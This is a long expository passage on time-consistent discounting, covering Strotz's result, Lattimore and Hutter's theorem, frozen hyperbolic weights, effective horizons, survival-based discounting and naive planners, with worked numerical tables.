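The 2011 proof used geometry instead. It represents the weights of t₁ and t₂ as an arrow in the plane, and the offer of r₁ at t₁ or r₂ at t₂ as the arrow (r₁, −r₂). The agent prefers the earlier reward if the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees, and it is indifferent if they are perpendicular. An agent that keeps to its plans must be indifferent to the same offers at age 1 and age k, so an offer perpendicular to its weights at age 1 is also perpendicular to its weights at age k. In a plane, two arrows perpendicular to the same line are parallel, so the weights at the two ages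 are proportional.

Both proofs imply that if an agent would revise its policy in some complicated environment, it would also change its choice between some pair of dated rewards as time passes. Checking such pairs is therefore enough to detect time-inconsistency.

The definition counts a change from indifference to preference as time-inconsistency. An agent that cares only about the present step, with weights 1, 0, 0 and so on at every age, has no preferences about the future to reverse. It is still time-inconsistent, because at age 1 it is indifferent between policies that it will distinguish sharply at age 2.

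### Strotz's result as a special case

The weights of a sliding function have the form d(k,t) = f(t−k). By the theorem, the row at age 2 must be a multiple of the first row, which means that for some positive number α

f(0) = α·f(1), f(1) = α·f(2), f(2) = α·f(3), and so on.

Each further step of delay therefore divides the weight by α, which is geometric discounting with γ = 1/α. Comparing ages 1 and 2 is enough to prove that no other sliding function is time-consistent. This is the discrete form of Strotz's 1955 result.

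Strotz worked in continuous time with a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period. Let λ(t) be the weight at delay t, and let u′(t) be the extra satisfaction from consuming a little more at date t. In the best plan made at date 0, the product λ(t)·u′(t) is the same at every date, because otherwise the person could gain by moving consumption between dates. When the person plans again at date τ, the product λ(t−τ)·u′(t) must be the same at all remaining dates. The original plan meets both conditions only if the ratio λ(t)/λ(t−τ) does not depend on t. This must hold for every τ, so the weight must fall at a constant proportional rate, and λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. Strotz called this the harmony case and explained that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

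Inconsistency shows up more readily in his saving problem than in a choice between two rewards. The person can adjust consumption by arbitrarily small amounts, so even a slight departure from geometric weights changes the plan. In a choice between two rewards, a slight departure changes the decision only if the ratio of the rewards falls in the narrow gap between the two ratios of weights.

When Strotz extended his result to more general problems, he also arrived at the condition of the later theorem, that the discount functions used at two dates must each be "a positive scalar multiple of the other". But he applied it only to a single function that shifts forward in time, in which case the weights must be geometric. Burness (1976), in *A Note on Consistent Naive Intertemporal Decision Making*, let the weight depend separately on the date of planning and the date of consumption. Drouhin reports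 the result that such a weight is consistent if it is a factor for the planning date times a factor for the consumption date. This is the continuous-time counterpart of α(k)·d(1,t). Lattimore and Hutter, who do not cite Burness, expect their proof to carry over to continuous time almost unchanged, because a continuous environment can imitate a discrete one by changing only at whole-numbered times. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proved that Strotz's result also holds when people do not know how long they will live.

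### Weights that are almost geometric

Strotz's result leaves open how far from geometric a sliding function can be if it violates the requirement only slightly. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, answer this question for stationarity, which is equivalent to time consistency for sliding functions.

Let f(n) be the weight at delay n, with f(0) = 1. Stationarity requires f(m+n) = f(m)·f(n), so the ratio f(m+n)/(f(m)·f(n)) measures the violation. If this ratio always lies between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε, then there is a number γ such that the logarithm of f(n)/γⁿ is at most ε in absolute value for every n. Small violations therefore do not compound as the delay grows. For ε = 0.05, the weight stays within about 5 percent of a geometric weight, even at a delay of a thousand steps.

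For quasi-hyperbolic weights, the ratio is 1/β when m and n are both at least 1. With β = 0.96, the violation is about 4 percent, and the weights are 4 percent below geometric ones at every delay except zero. Hyperbolic weights are not close to geometric in this sense. With κ = 0.2, the ratio is 3.8 when m and n are both 30, rises to 31 when both are 300, and keeps growing as they increase.

Chambers and Echenique also consider weights that fall strictly towards zero and violations that fade at least as fast, meaning that the ratio differs from 1 by at most Θ·f(m+n) for some fixed number Θ. The weights must then be exactly geometric, however large Θ is, so the violations of a sliding function cannot fade that quickly.

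An agent whose discounting is close to geometric can still reverse its plans. With β = 0.96 and δ = 0.98, a quasi-hyperbolic agent plans to wait for a reward of 100 instead of taking 96 one step earlier, but takes the 96 once it is immediate. It changes its mind only between rewards that it values almost equally, which suggests that it loses little each time.

### Freezing the first row

The theorem also gives a way to build time-consistent agents, which is to choose any first row and use the same weights at every later age, so that d(k,t) = d(1,t). Every time-consistent discount function has this form, up to rescaling that doesn't affect the agent's choices.

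Applied to a hyperbolic function, the recipe freezes the weight of time t at 1/(1 + κ(t−1)). To see how this agent looks ahead at age k, divide by the weight of the present step, which gives

(1 + κ(k−1)) / (1 + κ(t−1))

Since t − 1 is the sum of k − 1 and the delay t − k, this equals

1/(1 + κₖ(t−k)), where κₖ = κ/(1 + κ(k−1)).

The agent is therefore a hyperbolic discounter at every age, but its κ falls as it gets older. The delay at which a weight falls to one half is 1/κₖ, or 1/κ + k − 1, so it grows by one step with every step the agent lives. The table shows an agent that starts with κ = 0.2 per day.

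| Age in days | κ at that age | Delay that halves a reward's value | Value of 110 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 days | 91.7 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 10 days | 100.0 |
| 11 | 0.067 | 15 days | 103.1 |
| 31 | 0.029 | 35 days | 106.9 |
| 101 | 0.0095 | 105 days | 109.0 |

Like the sliding hyperbolic agent, this agent plans at age 1 to wait for 110 on day 32 instead of taking 100 on day 31. But on day 31 it values the 110 at 106.9, so it still waits.

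In *Hyperbolic Discounting Can Be Good For Your Health*, Strulik and Trimborn (2018) used frozen hyperbolic weights in a model of how people spend money on their health as they age. They fitted the model to an average American man from the age of 20, then replaced his weights with geometric ones that gave a constant lifelong income the same total value. He lived about four years longer with the hyperbolic weights. When the model also included smoking, the difference grew to about 14 years. Frozen hyperbolic weights fall steeply in youth but slowly later, so they give old age relatively more weight, and the man never revises his plan to save for medical care. These are calculations within a model, but they show that the harm often blamed on hyperbolic discounting may come from changes of mind rather than the shape of the weights.

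Lattimore and Hutter suggest frozen weights for artificial agents too. Their example is power discounting, with d(k,t) = t^(−β) and β greater than 1. An agent that uses it looks ahead over a number of steps roughly proportional to its age. This can help an agent that has to learn about its environment, because becoming more farsighted gives it a reason to keep exploring. A geometric discounter stops exploring after a while, because anything else it might discover would bring rewards too late to matter.

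### The cost of freezing

An agent with frozen hyperbolic weights can respond differently to the same offer at different ages. Offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow, it takes the 100 at age 1, is indifferent at age 6, and waits for the 110 at any later age. The sliding agent would make the same choice at every age. By Halevy's result, the choices of every time-consistent agent whose weights are not geometric also depend on its age.

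The frozen agent's choices also depend on its starting date. If two such agents with the same formula start ten days apart, then on the younger agent's first day, the younger takes the 100 while the older waits for the 110. Millner and Heal make the same point about groups whose joint preferences are time-consistent. Such a group behaves as if time had a fixed origin, even though none of its members does.

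It isn't obvious which date to choose for a person. Strulik and Trimborn start at 20, when economic life begins in their model, and the person they model then becomes more patient throughout life. They cite several studies in which patience rises with age, but also one in which people became less patient between 70 and 85, and another in which discount rates were lowest in middle age.

A designer can use the recipe to choose an agent's weights, but the recipe is less useful to an agent whose weights already slide. At age 31, such an agent prefers the choices that are best under its current row, and it has no reason to follow the row it had at age 1 unless something binds it.

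### Drouhin's more general model

A table of weights assumes that the importance of a date can be separated from the reward received on it. Drouhin drops this assumption. In his continuous-time model, v(c,s,t) is the value that a person deciding at date t gives to consuming an amount c at date s. The value of a plan is the sum of these values over all remaining dates. Drouhin calls the person time-consistent if, for every interest rate and every initial amount of capital, they never revise their plan. He proves that this is the case if and only if v has the form

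v(c,s,t) = a(t)·w(c,s) + b(s,t)

The factor a(t) must be positive and has the same role as α(k), since it rescales the value of every plan equally. The term b(s,t) does not depend on consumption, so it adds the same amount to every plan. The remaining function, w(c,s), gives a value to each amount of consumption on each date and does not depend on the date of decision.

This allows preferences that no single table of weights can express, such as discounting large amounts less than small ones, or becoming less willing with age to move consumption from one date to another. In Drouhin's model, a person can discount large amounts less and never change their mind, as long as their discount rate for a given amount on a given date does not depend on when they decide. Psychologists and economists have often treated the lower discounting of large amounts as an anomaly and linked it to time inconsistency.

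Drouhin also shows why it is easy to read too much into Strotz's conclusion. Strotz let satisfaction depend on the calendar date, as with the birthday champagne, and required only the part of the weight that depends on delay to be geometric. But a geometric factor splits into one part for the date of decision and one for the date of consumption:

e^(−θ(s−t)) = e^(θt) · e^(−θs)

The first part multiplies the value of every plan by the same amount, and the second can be counted as part of the satisfaction on date s. A hyperbolic agent whose weights are frozen to calendar dates therefore fits Strotz's harmony case. For this reason, Drouhin calls the exponential form a mathematical artefact. Strotz's result rules out non-geometric weights only if they move forward with the present, so the importance of future dates need not fall geometrically.

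### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires consistency in every environment. In a particular environment, an agent with sliding hyperbolic weights may never face a choice that makes it revise its plans. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs with a constant horizon seldom seem to be seriously inconsistent, presumably because few games reward endless postponement as the waiting game does.

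An agent can even revise its plans without any visible sign in its behaviour. Suppose an agent with sliding hyperbolic weights and κ = 1 has 100 units of food for three steps. If its reward at each step is the logarithm of the amount it eats, it divides the food in proportion to the weights.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at age 1 | 54.5 | 27.3 | 18.2 |
| Plan at age 2 | already eaten | 30.3 | 15.2 |

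The agent changes its plan at age 2 and ends up eating 54.5, 30.3 and 15.2. An agent with frozen weights of 1, 0.556 and 0.278 would eat the same amounts without ever revising its plan. Foresight would not change the first agent's behaviour, because with logarithmic rewards the best amount to eat at step 1 does not depend on how the agent will divide the rest. According to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Robert Pollak noticed in 1968 that logarithmic rewards have this effect whatever the discount weights. Donaldson and Selden showed in 1981 that unchanging preferences can account for the resulting behaviour. Someone who saw only how much the two agents ate could not tell them apart, but offering them the choice between 0.58 and 1 would distinguish them.

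The other main assumption is that the agent adds up its weighted rewards. Without it, even an agent that weighs all steps equally can change its mind. Suppose an agent dislikes uneven rewards, so it totals its rewards and then subtracts the difference between the highest and the lowest. It will receive 1 at step 1, followed by either 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.4. At age 1 the even option is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the uneven one 2.3 − 0.6 = 1.7, so it plans on the uneven one. At age 2 it considers only the two rewards still to come. The even option is now worth 1 and the uneven one 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, so it switches. With a plain sum, the reward from step 1 would add the same amount to both options and leave their ranking unchanged. Here that reward affects the ranking, so the agent changes its mind when it stops counting it. The agent could avoid this by continuing to count the first reward.

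Finally, the agent must have a best policy to keep to. If its life has no last step, Lattimore and Hutter ensure this by requiring that the weighted rewards the agent can still expect from step t on shrink to zero as t increases. This condition always holds when the weights add up to a finite number. Hyperbolic weights, sliding or frozen, add up to infinity, so whether the condition holds for them depends on the environment.

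## Lives of unknown or unending length

An agent whose life has no last step can compare plans by their weighted sums of rewards only if those sums are finite. If its weights have a finite sum and no reward exceeds 1, no plan is worth more than the sum of the weights. This sum is 1/(1 − γ) for geometric weights, or 20 when γ = 0.95, and it is 35.3 for quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.98.

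Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum for every κ. With κ = 0.2, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 15.7 over the first 100 steps, 27 over the first 1,000 and 61.5 over the first million. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 11.5, so the total grows slowly but without limit. A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore has infinite value, and so does a reward of 0.5. The agent cannot rank these two streams by their totals, although the first is better at every step.

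Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the hyperbolic weights to a power slightly above 1, which makes their sum finite. With a power of 1.01, the weight at a delay of 30 steps falls only from 0.143 to 0.140, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth about 500. But about 88 percent of this value comes from rewards more than a million steps away.

Without discounting, every weight is 1, and the waiting game has no best plan. Collecting one step later always brings a little more, so no collection time is best, and never collecting brings nothing. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes almost the same game and summarizes the result as "immortal agents are lazy". An agent that cares only about its total reward waits until its last step to collect if it has a known lifespan, and never collects if it lives forever.

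An undiscounted agent could still settle for a plan that is nearly best, such as collecting 0.99 at step 99. In other games, no plan is even nearly best. Suppose an agent that waits n steps will then receive a reward of 1 at each of the next n steps. Its total reward is n, which has no upper limit, so for any plan and any amount, some other plan earns more by at least that amount.

### When a best plan exists

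Lattimore and Hutter guarantee that a best plan exists by restricting how much the distant future can matter. For an agent of a given age, let M(t) be the upper limit of what any policy can expect to earn from step t on, using the agent's current weights. They require M(t) to fall to zero as t increases. This always happens when the weights have a finite sum, because M(t) cannot exceed the sum of the weights from step t on. Hyperbolic weights also satisfy the condition in the waiting game, where the agent can collect only one reward and its weight shrinks with delay, but not in an environment that offers a reward of 1 at every step.

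M(t) must cover all policies at once. In their 2011 version, Lattimore and Hutter only required the expected rewards from step t on to vanish under each policy separately. The undiscounted waiting game meets this weaker condition, since a policy earns nothing after it collects, and nothing at all if it never does. Yet the game has no best plan, so the 2011 theorem was false as stated. The journal version corrects this with the stricter condition on M(t). This excludes the game, where M(t) equals 1 at every step because some policies put off collecting until long after t.

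In the proof, two policies are close if they prescribe the same actions for a long time before they first differ. The agent has finitely many actions and observations, so there are only finitely many ways to behave during the first t steps. In any infinite list of policies, infinitely many therefore agree about step 1, infinitely many of those also agree about step 2, and so on. Picking one policy from each of these groups gives a sequence that converges to a limiting policy. This property of the set of policies is called compactness.

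Two policies that agree until step t can differ in value by at most M(t). Since M(t) falls to zero, value is continuous, meaning that the values of two policies converge as the policies agree for longer. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the upper limit of possible values. By compactness, part of this sequence converges to a limiting policy, and by continuity that policy attains the upper limit, so it is a best plan. Lattimore and Hutter also use compactness and continuity to prove that the successive selves of a time-inconsistent agent have an equilibrium policy.

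The waiting game shows what goes wrong without continuity. The policies "collect at step 1", "collect at step 2" and so on converge to "never collect", because each one matches it for one step longer than the last. Without discounting, their values rise towards 1, but never collecting has value 0. With γ = 0.95, the values of policies that collect late fall towards 0, so there is no jump in value at the limit, and the best plan is to collect at step 4.

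Shane Legg and Hutter proposed dropping the discount function and considering only environments whose rewards shrink on their own. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant because the environment can then include both the risks of waiting and any preference for early or late rewards. But a separate discount function lets a designer directly adjust how farsighted the agent is.

### How far ahead an agent looks

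An agent whose discount weights have a finite sum gives most of its weight to a limited part of the future, even if that future is endless. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps it takes for the agent's remaining weight to fall by at least half. Hyperbolic weights have no effective horizon because their sum is infinite.

After h steps, a geometric agent has γʰ of its remaining weight left. At any age, this weight halves in ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps, which is about 69 steps for γ = 0.99. The weights 1/(t(t+1)) each equal 1/t − 1/(t+1), so when we add them up from step k on, everything cancels except 1/k. This sum halves between step k and step 2k, so the effective horizon, measured as the time to halve, equals the agent's age.

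| Weights | Horizon at age 1 | Horizon at age 10 | Horizon at age 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| Fixed lifetime of 200 steps | 100 | 96 | 51 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| t^(−1.5) | 2 | 29 | 299 |

All four agents are time-consistent. A horizon proportional to the agent's age appeals to Hutter because the designer does not have to choose a time scale in advance. He adds that people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead.

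The horizon also determines whether an old agent's weighted average of future rewards matches its long-run average reward. Suppose an agent receives 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for three steps, 0 for four, and so on. Its long-run average is one half. Once the runs are much longer than the geometric agent's 69-step horizon, that horizon often lies entirely within one run, so the weighted average swings between almost 0 and almost 1. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon grows faster than the runs, and the weighted average converges to one half. Hutter proves that for any weights that never increase and have a finite sum, the two averages converge to the same value if both converge.

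### Why a growing horizon helps a learner

An agent that does not know its environment must sometimes give up reward to find out whether something better exists. Researchers often study this with a bandit, a set of slot machines whose payouts the agent must learn. Suppose one machine pays 0.6 at every step, and another either always pays 1, with a probability of 1 percent, or never pays. Trying the second machine once reveals which kind it is. The agent will probably lose 0.6 by trying it, but may gain an extra 0.4 at every later step.

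For a geometric agent with γ = 0.99, trying the second machine is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 1.5 percent. This threshold is the same at every age, so the agent never tries the machine. For an agent with weights 1/(t(t+1)), the present step makes up 1/(k+1) of the remaining weight at age k, so what it gives up by trying the machine matters less as it ages. At age 1, its best plan is to try the machine at about step 295, and it follows this plan because its weights are time-consistent.

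When payouts are random, a learner that discounts geometrically can settle permanently on an inferior machine. Its losses relative to always playing the best machine then grow in proportion to time, whereas with other methods they grow only logarithmically. Hutter showed in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a Bayesian learner whose horizon grows in proportion to its age can avoid this in bandit problems and some wider classes of environment. Its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start.

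The comparison counts every step equally, but the geometric agent gives later steps less weight, and by those weights it makes no mistake. A growing horizon is therefore an advantage mainly for a designer who cares about the long run.

A fixed horizon can also be too short for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated an agent that could take a reward of 4 at any step or work through six steps for a reward of 1,000. With the discount factor γ at 0.4 or below, the agent always took the small reward and earned 792 in 200 steps. With γ at 0.6 or above, it earned 33,000. Hutter remarks that a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A designer who does not know how long the agent's tasks will take therefore cannot be sure of choosing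 γ well.

The horizon also affects how an agent should explore. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recommends exploring for a whole effective horizon at a time instead of making occasional random moves. It analyses Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a possible environment at random, weighted by how probable each now seems, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. If the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discount function meets some mild conditions, its average loss per step falls to zero. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) presents a learning algorithm whose horizon lengthens as it runs, so it can run for any length of time. As the horizon lengthens, the algorithm also raises its estimates of every action's value to keep them optimistic.

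A longer horizon does not help if it makes the agent inconsistent. Suppose an agent of age k counts every step up to step k² in full and ignores the rest. In the waiting game, it plans at age 10 to collect at step 100, but at age 11 it plans to collect at step 121. Hutter warned in 2002 that such moving horizons can lead to very poor performance. If each step t has a fixed weight such as 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon grows as the agent ages, but the weights of future steps do not change.

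### Discounting as the chance of survival

The weights an agent gives to the future can also express a belief about how long that future will last. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) gives the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen when a flock of crows may eat them first. The hazard is the rate at which such losses occur, given that none has occurred yet. If the hazard is a constant λ, the berries survive a delay t with probability e^(−λt). A blackbird that multiplies the value of the berries by this probability discounts geometrically, with γ = e^(−λ). The weights are the same if λ is instead the hazard of the blackbird dying.

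In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that uncertainty about the hazard can produce hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the agent believes that the hazard is constant but does not know its value. Let its prior belief, meaning its belief before it has any experience, be an exponential distribution with mean κ. The density of this distribution is (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ), so small hazards are the most likely. The agent's chance of surviving a delay t is the average of e^(−λt) over all possible hazards:

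∫₀^∞ (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ) / (1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt)

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies the same reasoning to a lender who is unsure how likely a borrower is to default.

The weights fall slowly at long delays because agents with high hazards seldom survive that long. An agent that knows its hazard is 0.2 has a 0.25 percent chance of surviving 30 steps. If 0.2 is only the mean of its prior, the chance is 1/7, or about 14 percent, and most of this comes from the possibility that the hazard is much lower.

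If an agent discounts only because it may die, the sum of its discount weights is roughly its expected lifetime. Sozou's agent will certainly die, but its expected lifetime is infinite because its prior gives so much probability to hazard rates near zero. Halevy (2005) uses the more flexible gamma distribution, which turns the weight into a power of 1/(1 + κt). If the exponent is greater than 1, the expected lifetime is finite. The modified hyperbolic weights that Lattimore and Hutter suggest can therefore also be interpreted as survival probabilities.

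### What a survivor learns

An agent that is still alive after a time a has evidence that its hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the prior density of each hazard by e^(−λa), the probability of surviving so long at that hazard, and rescales the result:

(1/κ)e^(−λ/κ) · e^(−λa) is proportional to e^(−λ(1/κ + a))

This is again an exponential distribution, but its mean has fallen to κ/(1 + κa). With κ = 0.2 per day, the mean hazard is 0.1 after 5 days and 0.029 after 30 days. Frozen hyperbolic weights have the same values of κ at those ages, so the agent keeps its plan to wait for 110 on day 31.

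The agent never reverses a plan, whatever its prior. Let S(t) be the probability, judged at the start, of surviving until t. Once the agent has survived until a, its probability of surviving until t is S(t)/S(a). Dividing by S(a) scales all the remaining weights equally, so the rows of the table stay proportional. The agent learns something by surviving, but its plan already allowed for this, since what it would do on day 30 matters only if it is alive then.

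Omar Azfar reached the same conclusion in 1999 for an agent that also has a geometric preference for earlier rewards. Halevy extended this result to hazards that change with age. No pattern of mortality can make an agent revise its plans if it updates by Bayes' rule and the rest of its discounting is geometric.

Bayes' rule works here like the rule that keeps a group with different discount factors to its plans. Over time, it puts more weight on the lowest hazards, just as the group's rule puts more weight on the most patient partner.

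However, people's risk of dying rises with age, which works against a fall in the expected hazard. In Halevy's model, each person's hazard grows by a factor of e^b per year, but people do not know how frail they are. With an exponential prior, the expected hazard still falls over time if it starts above b. Adult mortality doubles roughly every eight years, so b is about 0.09. The expected yearly hazard would therefore have to start above 9 percent, which is far higher than the risk of death in early adulthood. The condition is easier to meet if the prior is more spread out, or if the risk is of a broken promise rather than death.

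Halevy also cites surveys in which people estimated their chance of reaching a given age quite accurately, but overestimated their chance of reaching a later age if they lived to the first. This could mean that they expect survival to reveal a lot about their frailty.

### A small chance of immortality

Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of being immortal and otherwise faces a yearly hazard of 0.1. Its chance of surviving t years is

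S(t) = 0.01 + 0.99 × e^(−0.1t)

A mortal agent survives 50 years with probability e^(−5), or about 0.0067. By Bayes' rule, an agent that has lived 50 years is immortal with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0067), or about 60 percent.

| Years survived | Chance of being immortal | Chance of surviving the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.906 |
| 25 | 11% | 0.915 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.962 |
| 75 | 95% | 0.995 |

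The agent uses the same table of survival chances throughout and never revises a plan, although an outside observer would see it discount by 9 percent a year when young and by 4 percent at age 50.

The chance of being alive in any future year is at least 1 percent, so the weights no longer fall to zero and their sum is infinite. A plan that brings 0.001 a year forever outranks one that brings 1 a year for a million years and then nothing, even if the chance of immortality were one in a billion.

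The condition on M(t) also fails in the waiting game. With one year per step, the agent still has a best plan at the start, to collect at step 3. But if it has not collected by step 93, it is immortal with a probability of about 99 percent, and from then on it has no best plan, because for every collection date some later date is better.

### What would produce real reversals

Survival risk leads to reversals if the agent does not update. An agent that keeps its original prior at every age has sliding hyperbolic weights, so after 30 days it judges its hazard as if it had just been born and takes the 100. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) classifies the beliefs that have this effect. An agent keeps to its savings plan if it has ordinary probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and has geometric time preference. It may revise its plan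 if it violates Bayes' rule or if its beliefs are non-additive, meaning that the weights it gives to living and to dying need not add up to one.

An agent can also appear to reverse its preferences if every reward has a new, unknown hazard. When a stranger promises 110 tomorrow instead of 100 today, knowing that somebody else has kept a promise for the past 30 days may not reassure the agent. An agent that starts from the same prior with each new promise makes the same choices as a sliding hyperbolic agent. In Cavatorta and Groom's (2019) model, doubts of this kind make the effective discount rate fall as the waiting time increases, even for someone whose underlying time preference is geometric.

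This may not be a change of mind, because the agent is comparing different gambles on the two dates. If it had known at the start that the promise would come from a stranger on day 30, it would have planned to take the 100. An experimenter who asks the same question twice may therefore record a reversal when the participant has treated the second offer as a new promise.

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of the reversals people report. They consider someone who decides in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on April 1 instead of eight hours on April 15. As April approaches and the task has not gone away, its hazard looks lower. In their view, this should make the person more patient than planned, and so even more determined not to postpone the task.

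Sozou's model in fact predicts no change, in either direction, in the person's choice between April 1 and April 15. The choice matters only if the task still exists on April 1, so the February decision already allows for the lower hazard. The chance that the task will last until April 15, given that it lasts until April 1, is the same in February and in March. The model therefore still doesn't explain why people postpone their taxes.

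### Waiting for berries

Dasgupta and Maskin propose a different explanation, in which the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. Blackberries are worth more but usually ripen later, though either kind may ripen early.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and due on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 140 and due on day 20. Judged at the start, each crop has a 4 percent chance of ripening on each day before its due date. The hazard from crows is 0.1 per day. Dasgupta and Maskin's formula gives the following values.

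| | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 47.4 | 52.2 |
| After 5 days, with nothing ripe | 65.2 | 62.2 |
| At the start, if early ripening were impossible | 36.8 | 18.9 |

The blackbird starts at the blackberry bush because the berries may well ripen early. After five days without ripe berries, some of that chance has passed. The raspberries have also lost some of their chance of ripening early, but they are due soon anyway, so the blackbird switches to them. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that under these assumptions any switch must go from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one.

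The switch is a sensible response to new information, and the blackbird would not have wanted to prevent it. Dasgupta and Maskin get a true inconsistency by adding evolution to the account. They assume that an animal can see how large a reward is and roughly when it is due, but not how likely it is to come early. Natural selection then gives the animal an urge to switch that is right on average. In a laboratory where food always arrives exactly on time, the same urge leads the animal to abandon a plan it should have kept.

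This explains why an animal might have an urge that works against its own plans, which survival risk with Bayesian updating cannot explain. But the result depends on how rewards typically arrive, and Dasgupta and Maskin point out that it can fail if only the nearer reward has a chance of coming early. They test the idea mainly against experiments with pigeons and note that other species may not reverse their preferences at all. They say a proper test would examine the decisions each species normally faces. The model predicts only the direction of the switch, so it gives no reason to expect weights of the form 1/(1 + κt).

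### Age and patience in people

If people discounted only because they might not survive, their patience would depend on how they expect their risk of death to change with age. Learning that they are robust would make them more patient, and rising mortality would make them less patient. *Age-Induced Acceleration of Time* (Lemoine 2016) adds that people may also become more patient because time seems to pass faster as they get older.

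In one old psychological model, the felt length of a delay is the delay divided by the person's age. A year then feels four times as long at 10 as at 40. Suppose a person of age s discounts felt time hyperbolically, with κ = 1, and does not foresee that time will speed up. The weight of a reward at age t is then

1/(1 + (t − s)/s) = s/t

For a given s, this is a multiple of 1/t, so all the rows are proportional and the person never changes their mind. Lemoine finds that people who foresee the speed-up keep to their plans only if they discount felt time geometrically, so this person would revise their plans if they foresaw it. People who discount felt time geometrically but don't foresee the speed-up revise their plans, because they become more patient than they expected. The exact cancellation depends on κ and on how felt time changes with age, and Lemoine notes that some researchers doubt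 whether the experiments on felt time measure the effect of age at all.

Lemoine cites five studies from 1994 to 2010 as evidence that discount rates may fall with age, even after controlling for income, and one from 2015 with contrary results. He suggests that the feeling that time speeds up with age, combined with rising mortality, would make discount rates fall and then rise over a lifetime, which fits one of the five studies. Comparing young and old people at a single date gives weak evidence of how one person changes, because the two groups also grew up in different times.

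A study in South Africa, *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*, found no significant relation between age and discount rates. People who thought they had little chance of surviving discounted heavily, as survival-based discounting predicts, but so did people who were most confident of surviving.

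## The agent that does not foresee its changes of mind

At every age, a naive agent finds the plan that is best by its current weights and takes the first action, assuming that it will carry out the rest. One step later, it plans again using the next row of its table and takes the first action of the new plan. Its behaviour therefore consists of the first actions of many plans, and it may never finish any of them. Lattimore and Hutter call this the mixed policy.

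*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. If it buys the membership, it can either go home at the next step or exercise, for a reward of −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, for a reward of 30. With hyperbolic weights and κ = 1, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home. An agent that sticks to its first plan, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, would exercise, while one that foresaw its change of mind would not buy the membership.

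Paying for a gym and never using it suits neither someone who wants to exercise nor someone who doesn't. *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) quotes a 1973 remark by Blackorby and coauthors that such behaviour, in retrospect, "makes no sense from any point of view". *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) describes a similar case. A woman heading for a vegetarian cafe doesn't predict that she will want to stop at a donut store once she is close to it. Her route is poor whichever place she prefers.

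Skalse and Abate prove that with geometric weights, the naive and resolute policies are both the best policy. With other sliding weights they can differ, and the naive policy is easier to follow because it depends only on the agent's present situation, whereas a resolute agent may also need to know how long ago it made its plan. If two plans tie for best, a naive agent's choice between them can matter, because the agent may later keep to one and abandon the other.

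Strotz described both the planner who foresees changes of mind and the one who does not. According to Tyson, Robert Pollak named them "sophisticated" and "naive" in 1968. Theorists then concentrated on sophisticated planners, because Strotz's treatment of them contained an error, and applied economists later assumed, with little argument, that planners are sophisticated. Tyson instead solves Strotz's saving problem for the naive planner. In continuous time this planner follows each plan only for an instant, so the actual path of savings touches each plan at a single point.

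### The waiting game solved

In the waiting game, collecting at step n brings n/(n+1) and ends the game. These are the results for four naive agents:

| Agent | Plan at age 1 | Actual behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-horizon, H = 2 | Collect at step 2 | Never collects | 0 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Collect at step 3 | Collects at step 3 | 3/4 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.2 | Collect at step 2 | Collects at step 2 | 2/3 |
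| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.98 | Collect at step 7 | Collects at step 2 | 2/3 |

The constant-horizon agent gives full weight to the present step and the next one. At age 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At age 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 one step later, so it waits again. The next reward is always larger, so the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never receives anything. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as the worst behaviour that inconsistent discounting can produce. A longer horizon doesn't help, because with H = 100 the agent always plans to collect 99 steps later.

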